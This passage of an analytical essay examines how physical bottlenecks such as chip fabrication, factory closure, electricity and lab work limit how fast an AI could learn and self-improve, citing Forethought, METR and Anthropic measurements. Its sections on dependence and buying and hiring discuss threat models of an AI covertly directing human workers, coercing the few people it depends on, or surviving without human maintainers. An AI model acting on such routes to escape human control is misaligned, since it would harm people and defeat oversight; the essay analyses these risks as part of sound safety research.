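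Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic used his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says the model may have been trained on it. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand and guided the search more closely than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

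If either of Mestre's explanations is right, Claude could not have found the system in 21 hours without help. Even if both are wrong, comparing 21 hours with four years is misleading, because the 21 hours cover only a search for something unusual, while the Copenhagen group says it had also worked out what kind of system it was. Scripps News also quotes Gustavo Sudre, who works on AI and brain imaging at King's College London, as saying that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge".

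Much laboratory work is still manual. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, thinks robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Anthropic says it is investing in hardware that would let its agents operate laboratory devices safely.

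## Dependence on factories, power and human labour

A laboratory staffed entirely by robots would still need people elsewhere, because its sensors, robots and computers come from factories that depend on mines, power stations and skilled workers. According to the infrastructure objection, an AI cannot get far ahead of people while people run the industry that equips it. People who raise this objection accept that an AI could learn something new, but doubt that it could do so quickly and with little outside help.

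### An early version and a recent one

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, posted on LessWrong by November 2011, argues that an AI without advanced nanotechnology would have to use existing factories. Such an AI could not make new kinds of computer hardware without the support of the whole world economy, or build an army of robots overnight. It might buy shares in chip makers and push them to produce better processors, but people would ask questions. The post also describes a vicious circle in which an AI needs more resources to become more intelligent but has to acquire them with the intelligence it already has.

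The circle slows only improvements that need new hardware, and an AI may also improve its software. The post's question about why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone is out of date, because AlphaZero did so in 2017, but its point about factories has held up better.

The strongest recent version of this argument comes from the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who was responding to *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR. Cotra's paper proposes a milestone for AI progress: a population of AI systems that could survive and keep growing without any humans. In a later debate with Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

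Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a certain machine from causing a certain fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. Failing that, a capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She may be right, but trial and error is slow in a chip factory, as making a single sensor shows.

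### From quartz to a gas sensor

Suppose an AI needs a new chip for its tomato-plant gas detector. In a common design, a coating on a tiny heated membrane changes electrical resistance when a gas reaches it. Bosch and other firms sell similar chips for monitoring indoor air.

| Stage | What happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Smelting | A furnace heats quartz with carbon and produces silicon about 99 per cent pure | Many firms |
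| Purification | A chemical plant turns the silicon into a liquid compound, distils it and recovers extremely pure silicon | A few firms for chip-grade silicon |
| Crystal growing | A machine pulls a single crystal from molten silicon, and saws cut it into thin discs called wafers | Five firms make most of the world's wafers |
| Fabrication | Machines add, pattern and etch thin layers, then remove the silicon under the membrane | Specialist chip makers, using machines from a small number of suppliers |
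| Finishing | Machines add the gas-sensitive coating, then test, cut and package the chips | Chip makers and packaging firms |
| Calibration | Somebody exposes the chips to known amounts of gas | The sensor maker or the buyer |

Some of these stages depend on materials from very few places. The molten silicon sits in a crucible of very pure quartz, much of which comes from the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Both mining companies there stopped work when Hurricane Helene hit in September 2024. They restarted within weeks, but people had to clear the roads and restore the power first.

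Turning a blank wafer into finished chips takes up to 14 weeks, according to Bosch's *Did you know facts figures and amazing truths about semiconductors*. Bosch's *Semiconductor manufacturing* gives a typical range of 8 to 16 weeks, with 200 to more than 1,000 steps. An AI that needed three versions of its chip, each based on tests of the last, would wait about six to eleven months for fabrication alone. It could shorten the search by trying many variants at once, since a 20-centimetre wafer holds up to 50,000 chips. It could also simulate designs beforehand. Bosch relies heavily on simulation because each run of wafers is slow and expensive, according to Bits&Chips' *Bosch’s approach to MEMS using multi-physics simulation*.

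More robots might not make fabrication much faster, because machines already do most of the routine work. The first wafers at Bosch's Dresden factory, in January 2021, took six weeks to go through about 250 steps, and Bosch's *First wafers pass through fully automated fabrication process* describes every step as fully automated. Bosch still planned to employ up to 700 people there, and the factory had taken about three years to build.

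An AI can often avoid this wait by buying an existing chip. Some sensors, such as the designed proteins described earlier, do not need a chip factory. The long wait applies when no available chip responds to what the AI is trying to measure and the new sensor has to be made of silicon.

### Computers that need replacing

The AI's processors are harder to replace than its sensors. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that one company dominates the supply of AI chips and another dominates their manufacture, using equipment from other firms. The most advanced chips also need machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers, according to the blog post *The Silicon Leash*. The gas sensor doesn't need these machines because its features are much larger.

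Processors also fail often in large computing clusters. In 2024 Meta published figures from 54 days of training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 Nvidia processors. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Faults in the processors and their attached memory caused nearly 60 per cent of the stoppages, or about one fault a year for every ten processors. Software handled almost all the stoppages, and only three required significant work by staff. Software can move the work to a healthy machine, but someone still has to repair or replace the faulty one.

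AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* puts the working life of an AI processor at about five to seven years. If processors last six years, a data centre with 100,000 of them would need to replace nearly 17,000 a year. Running them cooler and less intensively might make them last longer. An AI that lost its chip supply could therefore keep working for years if it still had electricity and someone to maintain the building, but its computing capacity would gradually shrink.

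AI companies already have trouble getting enough memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that AI processors need. In December 2025, Micron said it expected supplies to stay tight beyond 2026. The next month, the market researcher TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by more than half in a single quarter, as manufacturers gave priority to data centres. New factories will increase supply, but they take years to build.

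Electricity is also scarce in some places. In December 2025 PJM, which runs the largest power grid in the United States, held an auction for generating capacity for 2027–28. The auction fell about 6,600 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target, and data centres accounted for most of the growth in expected demand. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that once a region reaches its energy and water limits, better software or chips cannot fully make up for them, and further growth requires new infrastructure.

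These shortages limit how many AI systems can run, but not necessarily how good the software is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the two in a mathematical model. For illustration, the model assumes that the effective computing capacity of available infrastructure grows at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year, doubling about every 2.8 years. Capacity stays ahead of the software in one scenario, but in others there is too little to run everything the software could do.

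### Closure

An AI could overcome the objection if its machines made all their own parts. Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its parts, materials and energy that a production system makes itself. A car factory has very low closure, since it makes neither its robots nor its steel.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out how a machine could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his informal version, in which a robot lives in a sea of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. The robot picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and throws it back if not. After assembling a second robot, it copies its tape into the new one and switches it on. Von Neumann also designed a version on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and proved that a pattern on the grid could build a copy of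 itself.

John von Neumann's work answered the claim that a machine can only make something simpler than itself. But the robot in his example sits in a sea that already contains every part it needs, so the example doesn't show how a machine could make those parts.

In a ten-week NASA study in the summer of 1980, reported in Freitas and Gilbreath's volume, a team imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Robots would dig up soil, extract metals and other materials, make parts and assemble more factory. After a year of setting up, the seed would make 100 tons of its own machinery each working year. The team counted two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the long lunar night.

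If each factory builds its own copy, the number of factories after T working years is

N = 2^(T − 1)

or 512 after ten years. If they all work together on the next factory, they finish it sooner. Two factories need half a year, three need a third of a year, and so on, so N satisfies

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

which gives about 12,400 factories after ten years. By year 18 they would produce about as much each year as the whole of human industry did at the time.

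These numbers assume full closure, which for the team meant that the system makes all its own parts and materials, supplies its own energy and controls the whole process. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had concluded that a factory could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure for certain products. The team called the rest "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. An AI's sensors and processors are vitamin parts, so the parts it most needs for learning are among the hardest for it to make.

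The last few per cent also take much more raw material, because they require rare elements. The NASA team estimated how much lunar soil its factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. Full closure in materials would take 45 kilograms of soil for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used the 84 elements found in American industry. Either design could reach 90 per cent with no more than 14 kilograms. Designers could therefore greatly reduce the soil needed by avoiding rare elements, though some sensors and chips may not work without them.

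The NASA team found no logical reason why full closure should be impossible, but nobody has built such a factory or knows how small a working one could be. Later proposals start with partial closure. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) uses simple modelling to argue that landing 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years could start an industry that people would operate remotely at first and that would later reach full closure. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) likewise expects an AI to depend gradually less on people as closure rises, though its early growth would still benefit from trade with Earth.

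### How a few imported parts can limit growth

Suppose a machine weighs 100 kilograms and can make 96 kilograms of a copy from local materials. The other 4 kilograms are chips and bearings from outside suppliers, who deliver 4,000 kilograms a year. However fast the machines work, they can complete no more than 1,000 copies a year. If the process starts with one machine and every machine can make one copy a year, the number of machines doubles each year for the first ten years, then grows by only 1,000 a year.

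| Year | Machines with unlimited imports | Machines with 4,000 kg of imports a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 2,024 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 6,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 11,024 |

If only 1,000 machines can be built each year and each wears out after ten years, there can never be more than about 10,000 of them, because all the new machines would then be replacing old ones.

If each machine needs 4 kilograms of imports, 4,000 kilograms a year is enough for only 1,000 machines, however intelligent the system is. If the system redesigned the machine to need only 1 kilogram, it could make 4,000 a year. In the table, the system throws away the imports it doesn't need in the early years. If it saved them, the number of machines could keep doubling for about three more years. To avoid a limit altogether, the system would have to make the imported parts itself or get suppliers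 to deliver more each year.

### Buying and hiring

An AI could rely on suppliers, as companies and people do for most of what they need. It could order chips and pay for electricity, as AI companies already do for their systems. It could also hire people for work that robots cannot do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI systems could draw up designs and manage the people who build them.

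Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, treat AI-directed human labour as the first phase of rapid industrial growth. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could take over their work. He hopes people would refuse, but most would not need to wear an earpiece or even know they were working for an AI, since a purchase order from an AI looks much like any other.

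The 2011 post expected people to become suspicious of an AI that was gathering resources. Secrecy is less necessary now, because companies openly compete to buy as many AI chips as they can, and someone planning to use the chips for harm could place the same orders.

While people cooperate, an AI that depends on their factories can get chips as fast as other customers do, but it can't easily get them much faster. The memory shortage affects some of the richest companies in the world, and paying more mostly moves a buyer up the queue. An AI with good ideas could help its suppliers remove bottlenecks, though a new chip factory would still take years to build.

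### Dependence as a weakness

People could also exploit an AI's dependence by cutting off its power or refusing to sell it chips. This could make even a fast-growing AI easy to stop.

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed all humans today would not survive, because it would lose the people who run the power grid and make its replacement parts. A RAND study described by The Sociable lists the ability to operate without human maintainers as one of four things an AI would need to threaten humanity with extinction. This dependence on people is reassuring only if an AI cares about its own survival and correctly judges what it needs. Otherwise, it could do enormous harm while still depending on them.

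The number of people an AI needs also matters. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI might be able to coerce them or find enough volunteers. Lee thinks a machine economy would need many more than thousands for a long time, because the jobs that robots can't finish are spread across the world, in places such as a copper mine in Chile.

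Using the dependence as a safeguard would require people to act together. A single chip maker or government that refused to supply an AI might only lose the business to a competitor. ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines, but stopping its deliveries would affect future chips and leave existing ones running. People may also come to depend on AI to run hospitals, farms and power grids, which would make switching it off harmful. *The Silicon Leash* argues that neither people nor AI could safely abandon the other, and adds that mass unemployment caused by AI could destroy the demand that pays for chip production. That outcome is far from certain, because investment in AI and robots could replace much of the lost spending.

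### How fast factories could multiply

If robots could do all the work in mines, power stations and factories, human labour would no longer limit how fast industry grows. Forethought calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion. The most detailed recent estimate of its speed is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that AI can do any human job but invents no new technology.

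Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For instance, making steel takes ore, electricity and machinery, and making machinery takes steel. Von Neumann also worked out how to find the fastest steady growth such an economy can sustain, which is the highest rate at which every industry can still supply what the others need for the next round of production. Binder replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy also has to make.

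| Binder's assumptions | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Full automation, with nearly all output used for growth | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output used for growth | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Electricity supply, starting from today's economy | About 4 years, then another 2 |

The American economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. Extra machines would also be of little use today without workers to operate them.

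In reply to Lee's point about jobs that robots cannot finish, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. By the same reasoning, Lee's guess that people might keep 1 per cent of the work would allow 100-fold growth. This is a strong argument about how fast production could grow, if people can learn the remaining jobs and move to where they are. But an economy that needs people for 1 per cent of its work would still stop if they all refused to do it.

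The tables are less convincing about chips because they give averages for whole industries, which may not show a shortage of one kind of machine or skill. An economy could have plenty of electronics factories and still have to wait for ASML's machines, or for engineers who know why a production step keeps failing. Binder's estimate also describes an economy that is already automated. In his model of the transition, robot production takes several years to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots.

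Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for much faster growth, with an economy that doubles every week. The last phase they describe is atomically precise manufacturing, which builds things atom by atom and which nobody can yet do on an industrial scale. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* estimates that robots will double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doublings take a year each and this pattern never stops, doubling times fall towards zero within two to ten years, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration.

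A reader's comment on *The industrial explosion* suggests energy as the limit. Suppose solar panels power the factories, and each panel takes a year to return the energy that went into making it. Even if all that energy went into making more panels, the number of panels would double no faster than about every eight months:

doubling time = payback time × ln 2 = 12 months × 0.69 ≈ 8 months

To double every week, solar panels would have to generate as much energy in about ten days as it took to make them. Today's panels typically take several months to a little over a year, depending on the type and the sunlight. Binder's one-year estimate is compatible with these payback times, but weekly doubling would need a very different source of energy or a way to make panels with much less energy. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, also covers thermodynamic limits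 on physical growth.

### Robot labour in 2026

Factories around the world already use more than four million industrial robots, but most repeat a narrow task in a fixed place. An industrial explosion would need machines that can also do varied work such as repairs, wiring and construction. Cotra estimates that companies now make thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but accepts that they are not very useful yet. According to Binder, the best robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000.

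Binder and Cotra both think the main problem with robots is controlling them, which better AI could solve. Binder points out that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, including handling radioactive material and performing surgery. Lee thinks robot bodies are inadequate too, because human hands have far more touch sensors and can heal. He also cites Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and have become more common, but are still absent from most places. He isn't sure why, but suspects that repairs and low profits contributed.

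Space engineers had the same worry decades ago. Participants in a workshop quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* thought people on Earth could control many jobs in space by radio, but that the "indispensable person in space will be the repairman".

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, doing about $5,000 of work a week. In Lee's worst case, where an elbow motor wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, it would have earned a sixth of its price by then. A robot doesn't have to last as long as a human worker to be worth building, and in an economy that doubled every year, cheap machines with short lives could be the better choice. Repairs might be cheap too, but somebody would have to do them. For robots to take over making more robots, they would have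 to repair each other, and nobody has yet shown that they can do this outside narrow, carefully prepared settings.

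## What sets the overall rate of learning

Robot repairs, chip fabrication and plant growth all delay an AI that learns from its own experiments. But a delay matters little if it takes up a small share of the total time or if better equipment keeps shortening it.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only some parts of a program, and that the other parts soon take up most of the time. The usual formula for this, Amdahl's law, is

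S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

where p is the share of the original time spent on the work that speeds up, s is how many times faster that work becomes, and S is the gain in speed overall.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall gain if that share runs 1,000 times as fast | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | About 10 times | 10 times |
| 99% | About 91 times | 100 times |

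Suppose one turn of the tomato loop takes 100 days, with 30 days of thinking, 20 of preparing and measuring, and 50 of waiting for the infection to develop. If the AI thinks 1,000 times as fast, the turn still takes about 70 days. If robots then cut the preparing and measuring to two days, it takes about 52. Even faster thinking would hardly help, because almost all of the remaining time is spent waiting for the infection. As long as that wait takes 50 days, the loop can never run more than twice as fast as it did at the start.

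Under this law, Loosemore's picture of a thousand years of science in one year would require the delays that don't shrink to total less than nine hours for every year that research takes now.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same effect inside the company. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because Claude wrote most of it. Human review then became a new bottleneck. Claude now also checks each proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Other delays are harder to remove through automation. For example, Anthropic says that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

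### When thinking can replace experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps stay the same, but an AI that thinks very fast might avoid some experimental work by getting more out of old records or planning a smaller trial. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Here, it is the percentage by which a laboratory that minimises the cost of its results would raise its ratio of thinking to experiments if thinking became 1 per cent cheaper relative to experiments. The elasticity is zero if the laboratory needs the two in a fixed proportion, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame.

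A standard formula shows why this matters:

Y = (½T^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is the rate of discovery, T is the amount of thinking, E is the number of experiments and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(T × E). The table shows how Y changes if T increases a thousandfold and E stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in the rate of discovery |
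|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives the same answer as Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. The fixed number of experiments caps the rate of discovery at any elasticity below 1, but not at 1 or above. At 1, the AI still needs a hundred times as much thinking to make discoveries ten times as fast.

The elasticity probably isn't constant. Thinking can replace an experiment when old data already imply the result, but once an AI has worked out what its records contain, more thinking will replace fewer experiments. Even in AI research, where the experiments are training runs on computers, nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt in 2025 as inconclusive, and suggests giving research teams randomly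 chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Steps that keep getting shorter

A self-improving system may get faster with each round of improvement, so a single calculation with Amdahl's law is not enough to estimate its rate of learning. Forethought considered this in September 2026, when it asked whether a shortage of data could stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software and AI progress accelerates on roughly fixed hardware.

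Forethought accepts that good training data will be harder to produce once AI surpasses human quality, but it expects this to slow every later stage by about the same proportion. If each step would have been shorter than the last, that will still be true when every step takes 50 per cent longer. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

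Suppose each step brings the same gain in ability, the first takes 12 months, and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The total time approaches 24 months but never exceeds it. No real system could take unlimited steps, so in practice progress would speed up until something outside the calculation stopped it. The table compares this case with three others.

| Case | Length of the first four steps, in months | First 50 steps | Limit for any number of steps |
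|---|---|---|---|
| Each step half as long as the last | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 months | 24 months |
| Every step 50% longer | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 | 36 months | 36 months |
| Fixed two-month floor added to each step | 14, 8, 5, 3.5 | 124 months | None |
| Two-month floor that shrinks by 10% with each step | 14, 7.8, 4.6, 3.0 | 44 months | 44 months |

The second row supports Forethought's argument. Making every step 50 per cent longer delays the explosion by a year but doesn't prevent it. The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If the extra 50 per cent compounded, so that the second step took 2.25 times as long as it would have and the third 3.4 times, the limit would be 72 months. If the handicap doubled with each step, every step would take 24 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought expects a constant handicap because every new technique arrives without human tutorials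 and examples. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The argument also doesn't show that the steps would get shorter in the first place, only that data problems are a poor reason to stop expecting them to.

A time floor instead makes progress settle at a steady rate. With two months added to every step, the later steps each take just over two months, which gives about six steps a year. Two months is roughly the shortest time that Bosch gives for turning a blank wafer into finished chips, so an AI that needed a new silicon sensor at every step would face a floor of about this length. The later steps would still come almost seven times as quickly as the first, which took 14 months in this example.

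Acceleration returns if each step also produces tools that lower the floor. In the last row of the table, the floor falls by 10 per cent with every step, and the total time has a limit again. If ordinary industrial progress instead cut the floor by 10 per cent a year, the AI would still accelerate, from about six steps a year to about 17 after a decade, but the total time would have no limit. If the floor stopped shrinking at one week, progress would level off at about 52 steps a year.

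Much of the dispute over the fourth premise is therefore about whether better tools can keep shortening the slowest necessary step. Chemists have cut the time to make ibuprofen from hours to three minutes, for example, but one large improvement does not show that another will follow. An AI could choose questions whose slowest necessary step is short and make rapid progress on those, while its knowledge of slow processes such as ageing grew much more slowly.

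### Improving the software first

A software intelligence explosion could avoid most of these delays at first, because the AI would be studying a program. The computer that runs the program also records how well it works, so the AI needs no new sensor. Forethought adds that AI companies have full access to the place where their AI researchers work, so they can see which research tasks an AI does badly and create training data for them.

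Forethought says a software intelligence explosion starts when a company's AI systems, working without human researchers, would make about as much progress as its researchers would without recent AI. Because people and AI have different strengths, it guesses that together they might make ten times as much progress as people alone. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought argues that extremely dangerous abilities could then appear very suddenly through ordinary software improvements that feed back into AI research, even if no single improvement is a large jump.

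If this happened, the AI would already be far better at designing sensors and planning experiments by the time it began building sensors, but it would still face the same physical limits on how fast it could learn.

Forethought expects a second burst of learning after the explosion, when AI learns to do most jobs in the wider economy. If a thousand people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would collect about 300 years of experience in four months. Forethought thinks AI could learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year. It is less sure about companies' willingness to share their data than about the recording. But the recordings would mostly show what people already know how to do.

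### Computing power as a bottleneck

Software research needs experiments too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. If AI researchers multiplied but the stock of chips stayed the same, the researchers would have to wait to run their experiments.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made this objection in 2025. They estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of what AI companies spend on research, and used that share to measure how much it contributes to progress. On that assumption, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips multiplies total research effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26 per cent. Before they allowed for the fixed stock of chips, some of their estimates of the feedback were above the level needed for an explosion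 and some were below it. Allowing for it cut the estimates to a third of their original size, which put them all below that level.

The result would be less favorable to an explosion if researchers and computing power were harder to substitute for each other than this calculation assumes, because extra researchers would eventually add nothing. Ho and Whitfill also point out that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, since they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. But they think the existing data and models are too weak to settle the question, and they call for experiments that give researchers different amounts of computing power.

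People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that the number of experiments can grow without more chips. If a better algorithm needs half the computing power to train an equally capable model, the same chips can train twice as many models. AI researchers might also choose better experiments and stop the hopeless ones sooner.

This reply is strongest if small experiments reliably show what will work in large models. There is some evidence against that. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what could happen if an algorithm helps only when there is enough computing power to use it:

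C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is the AI's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the computing power for training. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but raising it further has no effect on C. The real relationship is probably less strict. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might have looked for different algorithms.

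Forethought concedes that this problem "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. It suggests that software might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve its estimate of the feedback. The problem threatens Forethought's forecast more than the data shortage does, because it could keep the steps from getting shorter at all.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

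AI can speed up AI research without causing runaway growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is 0.6, each improvement in AI leads to another 0.6 times as large in the next round of development, and the total never exceeds 2.5 times the first improvement. If the number stays above 1, each improvement leads to a bigger one. A system can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid below 1 for other reasons, such as extra investment.

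Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research resources had both roughly tripled each year. They also estimated that the score rises by 6.5 points when efficiency increases 2.7-fold (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale). The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent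 more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with using no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the early 2025 model used as the starting point. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, while 15 per cent per point would require a more than ninefold increase.

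Anthropic believes the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold. The calculation also combines a survey about one model with another model's score, and treats a person's output as the whole research effort. Most of these problems suggest that 9 per cent is too high.

The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms have been getting ten times as efficient each year, not three. With that figure and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent they measured. Their conclusion that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun is reasonable but depends on a number that researchers dispute. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may be too low for the newest models.

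Even if the feedback became strong enough, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI research more than others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts". If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI reduces one's share to almost nothing, efficiency doubles and then stops improving. They also think an acceleration is more likely in work that computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the economy as a whole. AI could then get much better at AI research without getting much faster at building or calibrating a gas detector.

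### What the companies report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at this level rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. None of the work had reached AL5.

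These figures do not mean that research has become much faster. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that the model did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration caused by AI, roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

Amdahl's law shows how both findings could be right. If the work Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the time and now takes none, research as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude collaborates on roughly another 64 per cent of the work. If that part also became 1.5 times as fast, research as a whole would be about 1.9 times as fast.

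Claude's progress also varies a lot between kinds of work. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, Claude, acting as judge, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

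Anthropic produced all these figures itself. It compiled the index from internal messages and documents, and it acknowledges the risk of using AI to rate AI's work, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. An AI company could benefit from making its models look more capable or less dangerous, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Outsiders also lack some of the most useful numbers. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers.

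METR has since examined some of the internal evidence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This outside check also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.
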